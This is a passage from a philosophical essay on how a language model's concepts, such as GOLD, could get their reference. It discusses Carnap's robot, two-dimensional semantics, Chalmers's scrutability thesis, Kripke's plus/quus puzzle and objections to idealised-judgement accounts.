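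Logical and mathematical concepts are more promising, because a model can use "and" correctly and count things without perceiving anything. These concepts could supply part of the definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79. But an atomic number is a number of protons, and "proton" would need to get its reference from elsewhere. If the first tier contains only logical and mathematical concepts, the model can describe only structure, and Newman's problem returns.

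The remaining possibility is that training gave a few of the model's states functions that concern the world, as teleosemanticists argue. The first tier might not have to be large. If feedback had fixed what the model's concept *harder than* refers to, the many sentences it has learned about hardness would help to fix what its concepts of gold, pyrite and diamond refer to. Piantadosi and Hill mention a 2021 study by Patel and Pavlick in which a few grounded examples were enough for language models to align their own structure with the real one. The researchers chose those examples and knew what they stood for. In ordinary training, the nearest equivalent is feedback from people who have checked the model's answers against the things themselves.

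## Judgement about fully described cases

Once a few of a system's concepts have fixed referents, we can use them to describe a case and ask the system whether another concept applies. Rudolf Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, proposed this method to find out what a speaker means by a word. He ended the paper by applying it to a robot.

### Carnap's method

Carnap imagined a linguist who knows no German and studies how one speaker, Karl, uses it. The linguist points at things and asks whether each is a *Hund*. Karl says yes to some and no to others, and won't decide about a few. The linguist can estimate the word's extension from these answers. The size of the undecided group shows how vague the word is for Karl.

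A word's extension doesn't settle its meaning. Suppose one linguist's dictionary translates *Pferd* as "horse" and another's translates it as "horse or unicorn". There are no unicorns, so nothing Karl, a German speaker, says about any actual animal favours either entry. W. V. Quine thought that a lexicographer choosing between such entries has nothing to be right or wrong about, at least until someone defines sameness of meaning. Carnap replied that the linguist can describe an animal like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or show Karl a picture, and ask whether he would call it a *Pferd*. Karl can answer without believing that such animals exist, just as people answer questions about unreal things when they discuss plans, dreams or fairy tales.

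Carnap defined the intension of a word for a speaker as, roughly, the condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. A linguist can test for it with any case he can describe without contradiction, even one that the laws of nature exclude. Sometimes the speaker has no answer. Karl can recognise every human being he meets, but he may not know whether *Mensch* applies to creatures halfway between a human and a dog, or a human and a hawk, because he has never had a reason to decide. Carnap concluded that Karl doesn't completely understand his own word.

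### Carnap's robot

We can find out how fast a car accelerates by driving it, or by studying the engine and calculating the answer. Carnap thought both methods could in principle reveal what a speaker is disposed to say, but nobody knew enough about the brain to use the second on Karl. Carnap therefore imagined a robot whose blueprint the investigator has.

The robot has three inputs: A observes objects, B takes a description in the robot's own language, and C takes the word under investigation. The robot then affirms that the word applies, denies it, or abstains. The investigator first uses the blueprint to calculate which observed properties at A lead the robot to apply certain simple words, such as colour words, which form a vocabulary *V*. The investigator then calculates how the robot would respond to any description in *V* given at B. The robot might affirm a word exactly when the description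 logically implies some condition *G*₁, and deny it exactly when the description implies another condition *G*₂. The boundary of the word's meaning would then lie somewhere between the two conditions.

Carnap considered this more powerful than questioning the robot, because it can give a general answer, while questions cover only the cases the investigator thinks to ask about. Descriptions can also cover cases that observation can't. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether the robot would apply some word to liquid iron at 60 °F. He can't calculate how the robot would respond to the iron itself, because his calculations assume that iron is solid at that temperature. Otherwise the robot's own iron cogwheels would melt. But he can calculate how the robot would respond to a card describing liquid iron at 60 °F.

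A text-only language model has counterparts of B and C, since a prompt can contain both the description and the word, but nothing like A. Carnap's investigator used A to establish what the words in *V* meant to the robot, so we need another way to establish this for a text-only model. A model that also takes images has a rough counterpart of A.

Researchers have something like the blueprint of Carnap's robot, because they can read every weight in the network. They can use the weights to compute the model's response to any one prompt, but computing responses one at a time still amounts to questioning the robot. Carnap's second method would require a result that covers every possible description.

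Bradley Allen has built a version of the robot from a language model. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) prompted a model to classify entries from the Wikidata database, using the International Astronomical Union's definition of a planet and the philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition of a woman. He found that the model could classify well, and that its stated reasons could help reveal problems such as faults in a definition. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen generalises this method and presents it as a way to realise Carnap's thought experiment, which he describes as giving the robot a definition and an individual to classify. But Carnap's robot receives only a word at C, and the investigator has to discover what the word means to the robot. Allen's procedure tests how well a model applies a supplied definition. To study the model's own concept of gold,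 we would have to leave the definition out.

### Two ways to consider a case

Carnap assumed that the condition for applying a word concerns observable properties. This works for "horse" but less well for "gold". He noted that old chemistry books listed many properties of a substance without indicating which were essential, and that chemists later picked out atomic weight, then position in Mendeleev's table, then the make-up of the nucleus. On his account, the word "gold" was becoming more precise. For Kripke and Putnam, the word already referred to one substance, and looks weren't enough to identify it. Putnam's Earthling would have wrongly called XYZ water if he had heard only how it looks and tastes.

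Two-dimensional semantics deals with this by giving each word two intensions. In ordinary possible-worlds semantics, an intension is a function from possible worlds to extensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) gives the example of "the greatest tennis player of all time", which it takes to pick out Roger Federer. If Federer had gone into banking, the description might have picked out Rod Laver, but the name "Roger Federer" would still have picked out Federer. Words such as "I" need a second function. When Hillary Clinton says "I could have been president", we use the actual situation to identify the speaker, and then consider what might have happened to her.

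Supporters of a generalised version of the theory think that "gold" and "water" work in a similar way. We can consider a world as actual, by supposing that things really are that way and always have been, or as counterfactual, as a way things might have been but aren't. In English we say "if it turns out that the metal in rings is something else" for the first and "if the metal in rings had been something else" for the second.

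### The table for "gold"

In two imaginary worlds, miners dig up a heavy yellow metal, jewellers make rings from it, and English speakers call it "gold". In world 1, the metal is the element with atomic number 79. In world 2, it is a different substance, Z, that looks and feels the same. Each world also contains a little of the other substance, buried where nobody has found it.

| | World 1 as counterfactual | World 2 as counterfactual |
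|---|---|---|
| **World 1 as actual** | element 79 | element 79 |
| **World 2 as actual** | Z | Z |

To fill in the first row, we suppose that we live in world 1, so gold is element 79. We then ask how much gold there would have been if things had gone as in world 2. The rings would have contained no gold, because Z isn't gold. The only gold would have been the buried element 79.

For the second row, suppose chemists announce tomorrow that they were wrong and that the metal in every ring and bullion bar has always been Z. Most people would probably conclude that gold is Z, not that nobody has ever owned any gold. They would then say that if the rings had been made of element 79, they wouldn't have been gold.

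The primary intension of "gold" is the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It gives element 79 if world 1 is actual and Z if world 2 is actual. The secondary intension is the row for whichever world is actual. As far as anyone knows, that is world 1, so the secondary intension gives element 79 in both columns.

We can evaluate whole sentences in the same way. "Gold is element 79" is true throughout the first row and false throughout the second. Its truth value changes along the diagonal, so we need observation to know whether it is true. But if world 1 is actual, gold couldn't have been anything else, because the sentence is true in both columns of that row. "Gold is the metal in our rings" is true in both cells of the diagonal, but in the first row it is false in world 2. A third scenario, in which jewellers have secretly always used brass, would make it false on the diagonal too, so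 we couldn't know it by reasoning alone.

The table is consistent with the lesson of Twin Earth. Putnam's Earthling and his double refer to different substances, but their word "water" has the same primary intension, which Chalmers describes as picking out, roughly, the dominant clear drinkable liquid. *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism* argues that a word's inferential role determines its primary intension, the primary intension and the environment determine its extension, and the extension and the inferential role determine its secondary intension. We can't learn the referent by inspecting a person or a language model, but we could learn how the referent depends on the surroundings.

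### The account stated exactly

Let *C* be a concept, *w* a scenario, and *D* a full description of *w* in basic vocabulary. For any object *x* in *w*:

*C* applies to *x* in *w* if and only if the subject, given *D* and reasoning ideally, would judge that *C* applies to *x*.

The primary intension of *C* is the function that takes each scenario *w* to the set of objects that pass this test.

"Given *D*" means supposing that *D* is true of the actual world. It doesn't mean asking what people in *w* use the word for, and a scenario needn't contain any people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a scenario containing only a giant lump of salt. We can judge that "Language exists" is false there, although nobody in the scenario could say so. There can also be gold in the streams of a lifeless planet. "Basic vocabulary" excludes the word "gold" and anything that implicitly relies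 on it. "Reasoning ideally" means reasoning without mistakes or limits on time and memory.

Chalmers usually defines a sentence *S* as true at *w* if and only if the conditional "*D* → *S*" is a priori, meaning that ideal reasoning could establish it without observation. This definition doesn't mention what anyone would judge. Carnap's intensions depend on what a speaker is disposed to say, mistakes included, while Chalmers's depend on what the speaker ought to conclude. The formula above falls between them, because it concerns the subject's own judgement but removes the errors. The formula agrees with Chalmers's version if reasoning counts as ideal only when it reaches the conclusion it ought to reach. The two could differ if "ideal" only means having more time and memory.

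### Scrutability

The formula is useful only if a full description would enable the subject to reach a verdict. This follows from Chalmers's scrutability thesis, which holds that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from a limited class of basic truths, without further observation. His main candidate for this class is PQTI, in which *P* contains the truths of microphysics and *Q* the truths about conscious experience. *I* contains the truths about who you are and what time it is now, which you couldn't work out from even a complete objective description of the world. *T* is the claim that nothing exists beyond what the description covers. The basic truths must use a limited range of concepts, and Chalmers excludes tricks such as coding the entire state of the world as a single number.

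To make the thesis plausible, Chalmers imagines a device called a cosmoscope. It can zoom in on any place at any time, recreate any person's experiences in the user's imagination, calculate what would happen if things were different, and mark the user's own position. With a cosmoscope we could look inside the brassy lump and find iron and sulphur. We could also trace all the metal that people have called "gold" and count the protons in its atoms. It is hard to think of anything else we would need to know to judge whether the lump is gold. Since the cosmoscope only presents what is already in the basic truths, Chalmers concludes that an ideal reasoner could use those truths directly.

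That doesn't yet show that the reasoning is a priori, because we might rely on something we learned from experience, such as how chemists treat new samples. Chalmers answers by adding any such evidence to the description. The description then includes whatever justified the conclusion, so the conditional no longer depends on having observed it. If the basic truths already imply the evidence, the addition was unnecessary. This argument seems good for evidence about particular facts, but it is harder to apply to habits of reasoning acquired from experience, because habits aren't premises that we can add.

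The bottom row of the table concerns a world that isn't actual, so the account also needs a generalised thesis. The thesis is roughly that for any sentence we can't rule out by reasoning alone, there is a complete description in basic vocabulary that we also can't rule out, and from which an ideal reasoner could conclude that the sentence is true.

### Verdicts without definitions

Scrutability doesn't require anyone to be able to define the concept. For a long time, many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier described people who had justified true beliefs but didn't seem to have knowledge. For example, someone might read the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Nearly all philosophers agreed with Gettier's verdicts, although they had no better definition, and later definitions met counterexamples of their own. Chalmers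 takes this to show that people can apply a concept to cases much better than they can define it. If the same is true of language models, a model could define its own concept of gold incorrectly.

No person could take in a complete description of the universe, and no prompt could contain one. Chalmers thinks that much shorter descriptions can do most of the work. The description of a case can use any concepts that are more basic than the one in question, provided that we arrange concepts in an order to avoid going in a circle. He also suggests that a concept might consist in a ranked set of simple rules, some conclusive and some open to correction. His example is knowledge, but we can write similar rules for gold:

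1. If *x* is heavy, yellow and shiny, then *x* is gold, unless a later rule says otherwise.
2. If *x* is a different substance from most of the samples people have learned to call "gold", then *x* isn't gold.

A thinker works through the rules until a conclusive one applies, and otherwise accepts the last provisional verdict. If no rule gives a verdict, the case is indeterminate. With these two rules, a thinker who knows only the lump's appearance may conclude that it is gold, but would withdraw the conclusion on learning that it contains iron and sulphur. So a thinker can mistake pyrite for gold and still have a concept of gold that excludes pyrite. The two rules don't cover every case. If half the samples had been one element and half another, neither element would make up most of the samples, and speakers might disagree about what to say.

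### Jackson's version

The philosopher Frank Jackson developed a similar theory. He calls the two functions the A-intension, for worlds considered as actual, and the C-intension, for worlds considered as counterfactual. His purpose is different, because he wants to explain how people communicate. If someone asks you to pass the salt, you know not to pass the sugar, although both are white grains. Jackson explains this by saying that speakers share conventions about what a word applies to, and that each speaker has an internal state, something like a template, that guides their judgements about cases. He compares this to grammar, which speakers follow without being able to state the rules, and which linguists reconstruct from judgements about particular sentences.

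For Jackson, an A-intension is therefore part of a shared language and depends on a real psychological mechanism. Chalmers's primary intension belongs to one person's use of a word on one occasion, and working it out may take a lot of reflection. Chalmers denies that speakers already know it implicitly.

Applying Jackson's version to a language model means looking for a stable mechanism that produces the model's verdicts, and there may not be one. Its verdict on pyrite might depend on memorised sentences about fool's gold, and its verdict on a newly described mineral on something else. The lack of a stable mechanism would be a serious problem for a Jackson-style account of the model, but it would matter less on Chalmers's version, as long as ideal reasoning led to a definite answer in each case.

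### Causal descriptivism

Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt relies on readers' judgement about a described case. Kripke gave his readers the relevant facts, and they judged that the name referred to Gödel. If they could work out the referent from that description, their understanding of names already took causal chains into account. That would weaken the story's apparent support for the view that a causal chain determines what a name refers to, whatever the speaker would judge.

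David Lewis drew this conclusion. His view, causal descriptivism, is that a speaker associates a name with a description that mentions causation, such as "the person causally responsible for my use of 'Gödel'". This description picks out Gödel even if Schmidt proved the theorem. Jackson similarly suggests that water might be the natural kind that has been the dominant cause of our community's past use of "water". For gold, the corresponding description would pick out element 79 in world 1 and Z in world 2, as in the table.

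On the idealised-judgement account, speakers need only be disposed to give verdicts that match such a description when they know the facts. They don't need to have the description in mind. Before reading Kripke, few people could have said that a name's reference depends on a causal chain, but most of his readers gave the verdict he expected.

### Can outside facts overrule the verdict?

Chalmers turns this into a general argument against theories on which causation or naturalness determines reference independently of judgement. He asks what happens when causation or naturalness favours one referent but a fully informed, careful speaker chooses another.

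If the constraint overrides people's judgements, even well-informed people could be badly wrong about what their own words apply to. In one extreme example, "Europe" refers to a rectangle, because a rectangle is a more natural shape than the convoluted area on our maps, and everyone is mistaken about Europe's borders. Chalmers also asks whether naturalness could overrule the definition of a vixen as a female fox, or a stipulation that "glub" means an octagonal table. That would make the theory even stranger. If naturalness can't overrule these, the constraint applies to only some words, and the most likely explanation is that speakers treat those words differently.

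If the constraint never overrules an informed verdict, the verdicts already take it into account, and it adds little to them. Saying that causation and judgement each determine the same referent gives no reason to believe in a separate causal constraint. Naturalness might still decide between candidate referents when judgement doesn't. Chalmers thinks this would be needed for at most a few basic words, perhaps only for "natural" itself.

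He adds that the linguistic evidence for these constraints comes from verdicts about cases, such as informed speakers' verdict that pyrite isn't gold. If naturalness could override these verdicts, they would be poor evidence for it. This doesn't quite prove his conclusion, since we learned about temperature partly from feeling warm and cold, and we now trust thermometers over those feelings. But we have evidence from physics for trusting thermometers, and a causal theorist would need comparable evidence that doesn't come from verdicts. Teleosemanticists claim to have it, because they defend their theory by how well it explains a system's successes. The argument therefore has less force against them than against Kripke's followers.

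Chalmers limits his claim in two ways. First, it concerns only informed and ideally reflective judgement, so outside facts can overrule the verdicts of someone who is confused. His example comes from Kripke, who imagined an operation, "quaddition", that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 for larger ones. Someone who means addition might malfunction and answer 5 when asked for 65 + 78, but they still mean addition, perhaps because that is what they should have computed or because addition is the more natural operation. Second, something other than judgement must fix the reference of basic vocabulary, as in any two-tiered theory.

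### Applying the account to an AI system

**Choosing the subject and the concept.** The same network can answer as a helpful chatbot or continue the diary of an eighteenth-century prospector, and the two may give different verdicts, so we have to stipulate which one we are asking about. If we want to learn about the internal pattern GOLD and not just the word "gold", we also need evidence that the pattern helps to produce the verdicts. If a researcher suppresses GOLD and the verdicts stay the same, the verdicts are probably evidence about something else.

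The vocabulary for describing cases about gold might include words for colour, weight, hardness, protons, people and naming. The test excludes the word "gold" by definition. It can't establish whether "proton" and "yellow" refer to the right things when the model uses them, because it takes their reference for granted.

The cases should distinguish between the concepts the model might have, and the wording must make clear that the model should take each case as actual. In case 1, the metal in rings and bullion is element 79, and someone finds a brassy yellow lump of iron and sulphur. In case 2, the metal in rings has always been a different metal, Z, and miners have just dug up a yellow bar of element 79. In case 3, the metal in rings is element 79, but English speakers have always called it "sunmetal" and used "gold" for silver. We then ask the model whether the object in each case is gold.

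| Object | If GOLD is for the kind of metal in rings | If GOLD is for anything yellow and shiny | If GOLD is for whatever people call "gold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the lump of pyrite | no | yes | no |
| Case 2: the bar of element 79 | no | yes | no |
| Case 3: a ring of "sunmetal" | yes | yes | no |

The last column describes a concept that defers to the community, like the concept of arthritis that Burge's patient has. Case 1 alone wouldn't distinguish it from the concept in the first column. A model might also judge that the bar in case 2 is gold and the pyrite in case 1 isn't. That would suggest a fourth concept, on which gold is element 79 by definition. A chemist might have such a concept, and so might a model whose training text repeats the definition thousands of times.

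Suppose we word case 1 in twenty ways and the model answers "not gold" seventeen times. On this account, the ideal verdict is what the model would conclude if it made no mistakes, so the other three answers could be right, though this is unlikely. We can let the model reason for longer, point out contradictions between its answers, and check whether they converge. Convergence is evidence about the ideal verdict but doesn't define it, because a model could also converge on an error. We would also need evidence that these steps improve the model's reasoning without changing its concept. Telling it the atomic number of gold, for instance, would contaminate the test.

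**Reading off the result.** The ideal verdicts in all scenarios make up the primary intension, by definition. To find the actual extension, we also need facts about the world. If the verdicts follow the first column of the table, and the metal in rings really is element 79, then the concept refers to element 79 and the model's earlier response to the brassy lump was a mistake. If they follow the second column, pyrite is in the concept's extension and the earlier response was correct, even if this might surprise an English speaker.

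The last step assumes that ideal verdicts determine reference. This claim is not a definition, and no test on a model could establish it. Two-dimensional semantics doesn't establish it either because, as Chalmers points out, the framework uses a priori inferences to describe contents but leaves open whether the contents depend on the inferences or the inferences on the contents. A teleosemanticist could accept that the table correctly records the verdicts the model would give, and still hold that GOLD refers to whatever the training gave it the function of tracking.

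## Objections to idealised judgement

On the idealised-judgement account, a concept applies to whatever the system would judge it applies to if it had a full description and reasoned ideally. Ideal reasoning has to exclude mistakes, but whether a judgement is a mistake depends on what the concept applies to, which is what the account was meant to explain. For example, a system that calls pyrite gold has made a mistake that ideal reasoning would remove if GOLD stands for the element, but no mistake if GOLD stands for anything yellow and shiny.

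### Plus and quus

The best-known version of this problem comes from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We ask her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

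All her earlier sums fit both plus and quus. If she meant quus, the right answer was 5, and 125 was a mistake. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

Her past answers don't settle it. Nor does an instruction she once gave herself, such as "count the two heaps together", because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. A more promising answer is that she is disposed to say 125 and not 5. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, sets out Kripke's two objections to it. First, addition has an answer for every pair of numbers, while a person's dispositions are finite. Second, people have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose she tends to forget to carry, so she adds 8 and 7, writes 5, adds 6 and 5, and answers 115. If her dispositions determined what she meant, she would mean a third function, on which 115 is correct. But 115 is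 a mistake, because what she ought to say can differ from what she is disposed to say.

A language model's dispositions are easier to state than a person's, because its weights determine the probability of every continuation of every prompt it can take. But the model's dispositions are also finite, since some numbers are too long to fit in any prompt. Its responses therefore match addition no better than they match a function that differs from addition only for those numbers.

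If we say that she would answer 125 with unlimited memory and attention, we already assume that she is adding. Suppose a second woman means quus and answers 125 out of carelessness. Improving her attention should lead her to 5. If the two women have the same dispositions, adding memory and attention doesn't determine which answer we should move them towards.

Chalmers replies that we can define addition using more basic concepts. If *s*(*b*) is the next number after *b*, then:

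*a* + 0 = *a*

*a* + *s*(*b*) = *s*(*a* + *b*)

Quus breaks the second rule. 56 quus 56 is 112, so 56 quus 57 should be 113, but it is 5. Someone who accepts the rule for all numbers therefore doesn't mean quus, and the answer 115 is a mistake by her own standards. The sceptic can then ask what makes *s* stand for the next number, rather than for a function that gives a different result for some number larger than any she will ever reach. Chalmers puts the concept of the next number in the first tier of his theory, where something other than judgement has to fix its reference. So his reply works for "plus" only if we can answer the sceptic about *s* in some other way.

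### Can we state the ideal conditions?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains that the puzzle concerns the belief that 68 plus 57 is 125 as much as the sentence. Colin McGinn doubted that it could apply to symbols inside the mind, because he couldn't see what would count as using such a symbol incorrectly, given one's earlier use of it. Boghossian answers that correctness depends on what a symbol means, not on whether its use matches earlier use. Any symbol that means green, whether a spoken word or an internal state, applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to others. GOLD likewise applies correctly to whatever it refers to and incorrectly to everything else.

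Boghossian then considers theories that select some of a subject's dispositions as the ones that determine meaning. Such a theory has to describe conditions *O* for which this holds:

If *O* obtains, then the subject judges that *x* is *R* only if *x* is *R*.

He sets two requirements. *O* must rule out error, and we must be able to describe *O* without using notions such as meaning, belief or truth, since the theory would otherwise assume what it is supposed to explain.

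Agreement with other people doesn't meet the first requirement. If a cow on a dark night looks enough like a horse to fool one person, Boghossian says, it will fool 17,000 people just like them. If agreement fixed meaning, "horse" would then mean horse-or-cow. Taking a majority vote among a language model's answers has the same problem. If something in the weights leads the model to misjudge brassy lumps, 17,000 samples from those weights will mostly repeat the mistake.

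Putting one subject in better conditions raises a different difficulty, because people's judgements depend on their other beliefs. Boghossian's example is Neil, who sees a currawong and takes it for a magpie. He might do so because he thinks magpies look like that or that there are no other birds nearby, or because the Pope has said it is a magpie and Neil trusts the Pope on everything. The optimal conditions would have to exclude every belief that could make Neil take a currawong for a magpie. There is no end to such beliefs, and it is hard to see how we could pick them out except by their content.

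Boghossian's examples are judgements about things a person perceives, and a full description removes many sources of error in such judgements. A model that believes a certain valley contains only gold may mistake a lump of something else from there for gold. The belief matters much less once the description gives the composition of the lump and of everything people have called "gold". But describing a case, supposing the description is true and reasoning from it all involve content, so the account can't explain content in terms of facts that don't involve content. Chalmers concedes this, and claims only that the account might explain the content of one concept without presupposing that content.

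Some theories define optimal conditions as those in which the subject's cognitive mechanisms work as they are supposed to. Boghossian thinks such a definition could conceivably capture how a subject ought to respond, if it described proper functioning without mentioning content. But he applies his argument about background beliefs to these theories too. Neil's mechanisms might be working perfectly well when he trusts a mistaken informant. Even if teleosemanticists can answer Boghossian, they would be using the history of selection or training to determine which verdicts are mistakes, so the verdicts would no longer determine content by themselves.

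### General norms of reasoning

Another reply to the charge of circularity is to use only norms that apply whatever a concept means. For example, reasoners shouldn't contradict themselves, forget a premise or change their answer because of irrelevant wording. Suppose a model classifies a lump as gold when a description mentions its colour before iron, but not when the order is reversed. The model has made a mistake whether GOLD stands for the element or for anything yellow. But these norms don't determine which verdict to keep, and someone who consistently uses quus violates none of them.

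Chalmers considers a more demanding kind of norm, which concerns what a subject ought to conclude from a description without further observation. Such norms would select the right verdicts, but they seem to depend on content, since whether you ought to infer "this is gold" from a description depends on what "gold" means. He therefore looks for psychological signs of the inferences that constitute a concept. One possible sign, from Christopher Peacocke, is that the thinker finds the inference compelling without relying on any other premise. Another is that the thinker would never give it up. A third is that making the inference has a distinctive feel, but this is little help with an AI system that may feel nothing.

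None of these signs is reliable. A model might infer "this is valuable" directly from "this is gold" and never give up that inference, although gold could lose its value and still be gold. Chalmers regards the problem of identifying the right inferences as the most serious objection to his theory, and says he is "far from entirely confident" that anyone can solve it.

### Do the best judgements fix the facts or track them?

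The circularity matters only if ideal judgements are what give a concept its reference. The philosopher Crispin Wright asks of any subject matter whether the best judgements determine the facts or track them. If people with a good sense of humour, who know the background, find a joke funny, their reaction may be what makes it funny. If careful people measure a table and judge that it is square, they are right because of its sides and corners, which would have been the same if nobody had measured them. The best judges could be right every time in both cases, so we can't tell from their record whether their judgements determine the facts. Boghossian similarly notes that although we are authoritative about our own pains, nobody concludes that a pain consists in the judgement that one has it.

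Wright proposes conditions that best judgements must meet to fix the facts. One is that we can say what makes a judgement one of the best, beyond saying that it was made in whatever way it takes to be right. Another is that we can do this without assuming the facts in question. The idealised-judgement account fails the second of these conditions if we apply it to all concepts at once, for Boghossian's reasons. It does better if we apply it only to GOLD and something else has already fixed what the system's basic concepts refer to. Ideal verdicts might then fix the reference of GOLD, but only if someone finds a way to identify errors without assuming what GOLD refers to.

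If ideal verdicts only track reference, there is no circularity. Something else, such as the function GOLD acquired in training, determines what GOLD refers to, and we use the system's verdicts to find out what that is. A verdict is mistaken when it doesn't match the referent, just as a thermometer is faulty when its reading doesn't match the temperature. But then we need a reason to trust the verdicts. If training shaped both GOLD and the parts of the network that produce answers about gold, we would expect those answers to be a good guide to what GOLD refers to when the system has the relevant facts. If the answers came mainly from memorised definitions, they could be a poor guide, however consistent they were.

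### Conditions that change the concept

Another difficulty with asking what a system would judge under better conditions is that those conditions might change its concept. This is an instance of the conditional fallacy, in which something is defined by what would happen under a certain condition, but bringing about that condition would change the thing we want to know about. Such a definition fails whenever this happens. For example, suppose we say that a person is awake if and only if they would say yes if someone loudly asked whether they were awake. This definition counts many sleeping people as awake, because the question would wake them.

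Suppose a model's concept GOLD applies to anything yellow and shiny. We teach the model chemistry, let it reflect for a long time, and then ask whether pyrite is gold. If it answers no, that answer may be correct by the standards of a new concept it acquired along the way. Real examples are hard to classify. English speakers once called whales "fish", and we can say either that they were wrong about whales or that they had a broader concept than ours. The later verdict that whales aren't fish doesn't by itself show which is true.

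Wright avoids the fallacy by using a weaker formula: if the ideal conditions hold, the concept applies to a thing if and only if the subject judges that it does. This formula doesn't cover subjects outside those conditions, so it can't misdescribe them. But it also doesn't cover the model we want to know about, because that model isn't in those conditions.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001) suggest a better reply in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. They point out that people can apply a concept to a described case without believing the description. We can therefore ask the present system a conditional question, such as "If the world is like this, is the lump gold?" The system answers with the concept it has now, so we aren't predicting the opinion of a better-educated successor.

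Researchers can keep a language model's weights fixed and start a new conversation for each case, so that no question changes how the model treats the next one, which they can't do with a person. But a model can also pick up a new use of a word within a single prompt, and a description thousands of words long may teach it one. The same problem arises if we need verdicts on complete descriptions of the universe, which only a vastly enlarged system could read. Kripke doubted that there is any definite fact about what a person with such enlarged capacities would say. Chalmers is somewhat more optimistic, but he prefers to rely on simple inferences that thinkers can actually make.

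### Different ways of idealising

Even if the concept stays the same, several equally good ways of improving a system's reasoning may lead to different verdicts. Chalmers and Jackson judge that if two different liquids filled the oceans and lakes in roughly equal amounts, there would be two sorts of water. If one liquid were dominant and the other existed only in small pockets, they think we might count only the dominant one as water.

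We can use these two verdicts to construct a problem about gold. Suppose the metal in rings and bullion is a mixed stock of element 79 and the lookalike Z. If Z makes up 50 per cent of the stock, a system judges that a ring made of Z is gold. If Z makes up 1 per cent, it judges that the ring isn't gold. We want its ideal verdict when Z makes up 30 per cent. The system decides hard cases by comparing them with cases it has already decided, and it keeps its verdict when Z's share differs by only one percentage point.

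| Order in which the system considers the cases | Steps to reach 70–30 | Verdict on the Z ring |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50–50 and works up | 20 | gold |
| Starts at 99–1 and works down | 29 | not gold |

The system has the same information and uses the same method in both orders, and no step contradicts the one before it. If it compared the two results, it would notice the conflict and have to decide where to draw the line, which might depend on which examples it considered next. Polling a hundred fresh copies about the 70–30 case would give an answer, but we would need a reason to prefer polling to reflection.

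A similar problem arises in metaethics, for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Supporters of this view have to say which idealisation counts. It obviously requires full information, but people may end up with different values if they learn the same facts in a different order. If people's actual preferences determine the method of idealisation, those preferences may conflict, and people could not be wrong about the method. If their idealised preferences determine it, we must already know which idealisation to use. Someone could also be brainwashed into new values and then sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

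The comparison also shows that the answer to Wright's question affects how we can choose a method. On this view of value, nothing outside the idealised attitudes makes one outcome correct, so we can't choose a method by how often it gets the right answer. The same would be true of reference if ideal judgement fixed it. If ideal judgement only tracks reference, we can prefer the methods that do best on cases where we have other evidence of what a concept refers to.

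Someone who thinks that judgement fixes reference can accept some indeterminacy. Chalmers says that if several primary intensions fit a subject's inferences equally well, the concept's content is indeterminate between them. It would then be indeterminate whether GOLD applies to the Z ring in the 70–30 case, but GOLD would still exclude pyrite if every reasonable method agreed that it does. Most ordinary words have borderline cases of this kind. Disagreement between reasonable methods would be a problem for the account only if it extended to central cases.

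### Are the verdicts a priori?

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that we could work out truths about water or life from physics by reasoning alone. They were responding to arguments about consciousness, but if they are right, a full description plus ideal reasoning won't always yield a verdict. They argue that no definition of "water" is good enough to support the inference. Chalmers and Jackson reply that Gettier's readers needed no definition of knowledge to judge his cases.

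One of Block and Stalnaker's examples is about boiling on Twin Earth, where the liquid in kettles is XYZ and "boiling" names the process that XYZ undergoes. We give someone there a complete physical description of H2O boiling. She would say that if there were H2O and it behaved like that, it wouldn't be boiling. So, they argue, no one can work out from the description by reasoning alone that the H2O is boiling. Chalmers and Jackson answer that she is considering the H2O as counterfactual. She should instead suppose that the liquid in her own kettle has always been H2O and has always behaved like that. In the table for "gold" in the previous section, Block and Stalnaker are reading along a row, but the claim was about the diagonal.

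Block and Stalnaker also describe someone on Earth who has never heard of molecules. She can't tell from a physical theory whether it describes the liquid around her or one on a distant planet, so she needs experience to make the connection. Chalmers and Jackson reply that the description should include her own location. Another example is "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does. A description of the physical facts doesn't exclude it, but Chalmers and Jackson's full description does, because it includes the claim that nothing exists beyond what it covers.

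These answers deal well with the examples, but each makes the description longer. No real prompt contains all the physics, experiences and locations that the full version requires, so a model fills the gaps with what it learned in training. For example, its verdict on a briefly described lump may depend on the training text about mines. Even if the ideal conditional is a priori, the verdict an experimenter records probably isn't.

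The philosopher Laura Schroeter argues that such verdicts are neither a priori nor stable enough to define a concept's content. A jeweller, for example, might judge metals mainly by colour and weight, and answer a conditional question about an odd sample accordingly. Over the years she sees how much chemists can explain by composition, relies more on it herself, and answers the same question differently. Her new answer seems reasonable, and she still seems to be talking about the same thing. But if experience gave her good reason to change her answer, neither answer simply reveals what she meant all along.

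Chalmers and Jackson could add the chemists' successes to the description and ask the younger jeweller to take them into account. This works if she would respond to a description of those successes as she later responded to the successes themselves, but she might not. They could also accept that her intension changed. They already allow that two people can use a name with different intensions, and Chalmers thinks such people can still communicate if the intensions are similar and share a referent. The jeweller's old and new intensions might both pick out element 79 in the actual world. But if her intension changed, no single function from scenarios to extensions is the content of her concept throughout her career.

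Stalnaker uses a similar two-dimensional table without assuming that anyone has a priori access to its contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he uses it to describe what people communicate when they are partly ignorant or mistaken about what their words mean. Each row represents a world and records what a sentence would mean if people used it there. A similar row for a language model would record what GOLD would refer to if the training text had come from the world where rings are made of Z. We would need a theory of reference to fill in that row, and the model's own verdicts wouldn't be enough.

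### Which dispositions belong to the system?

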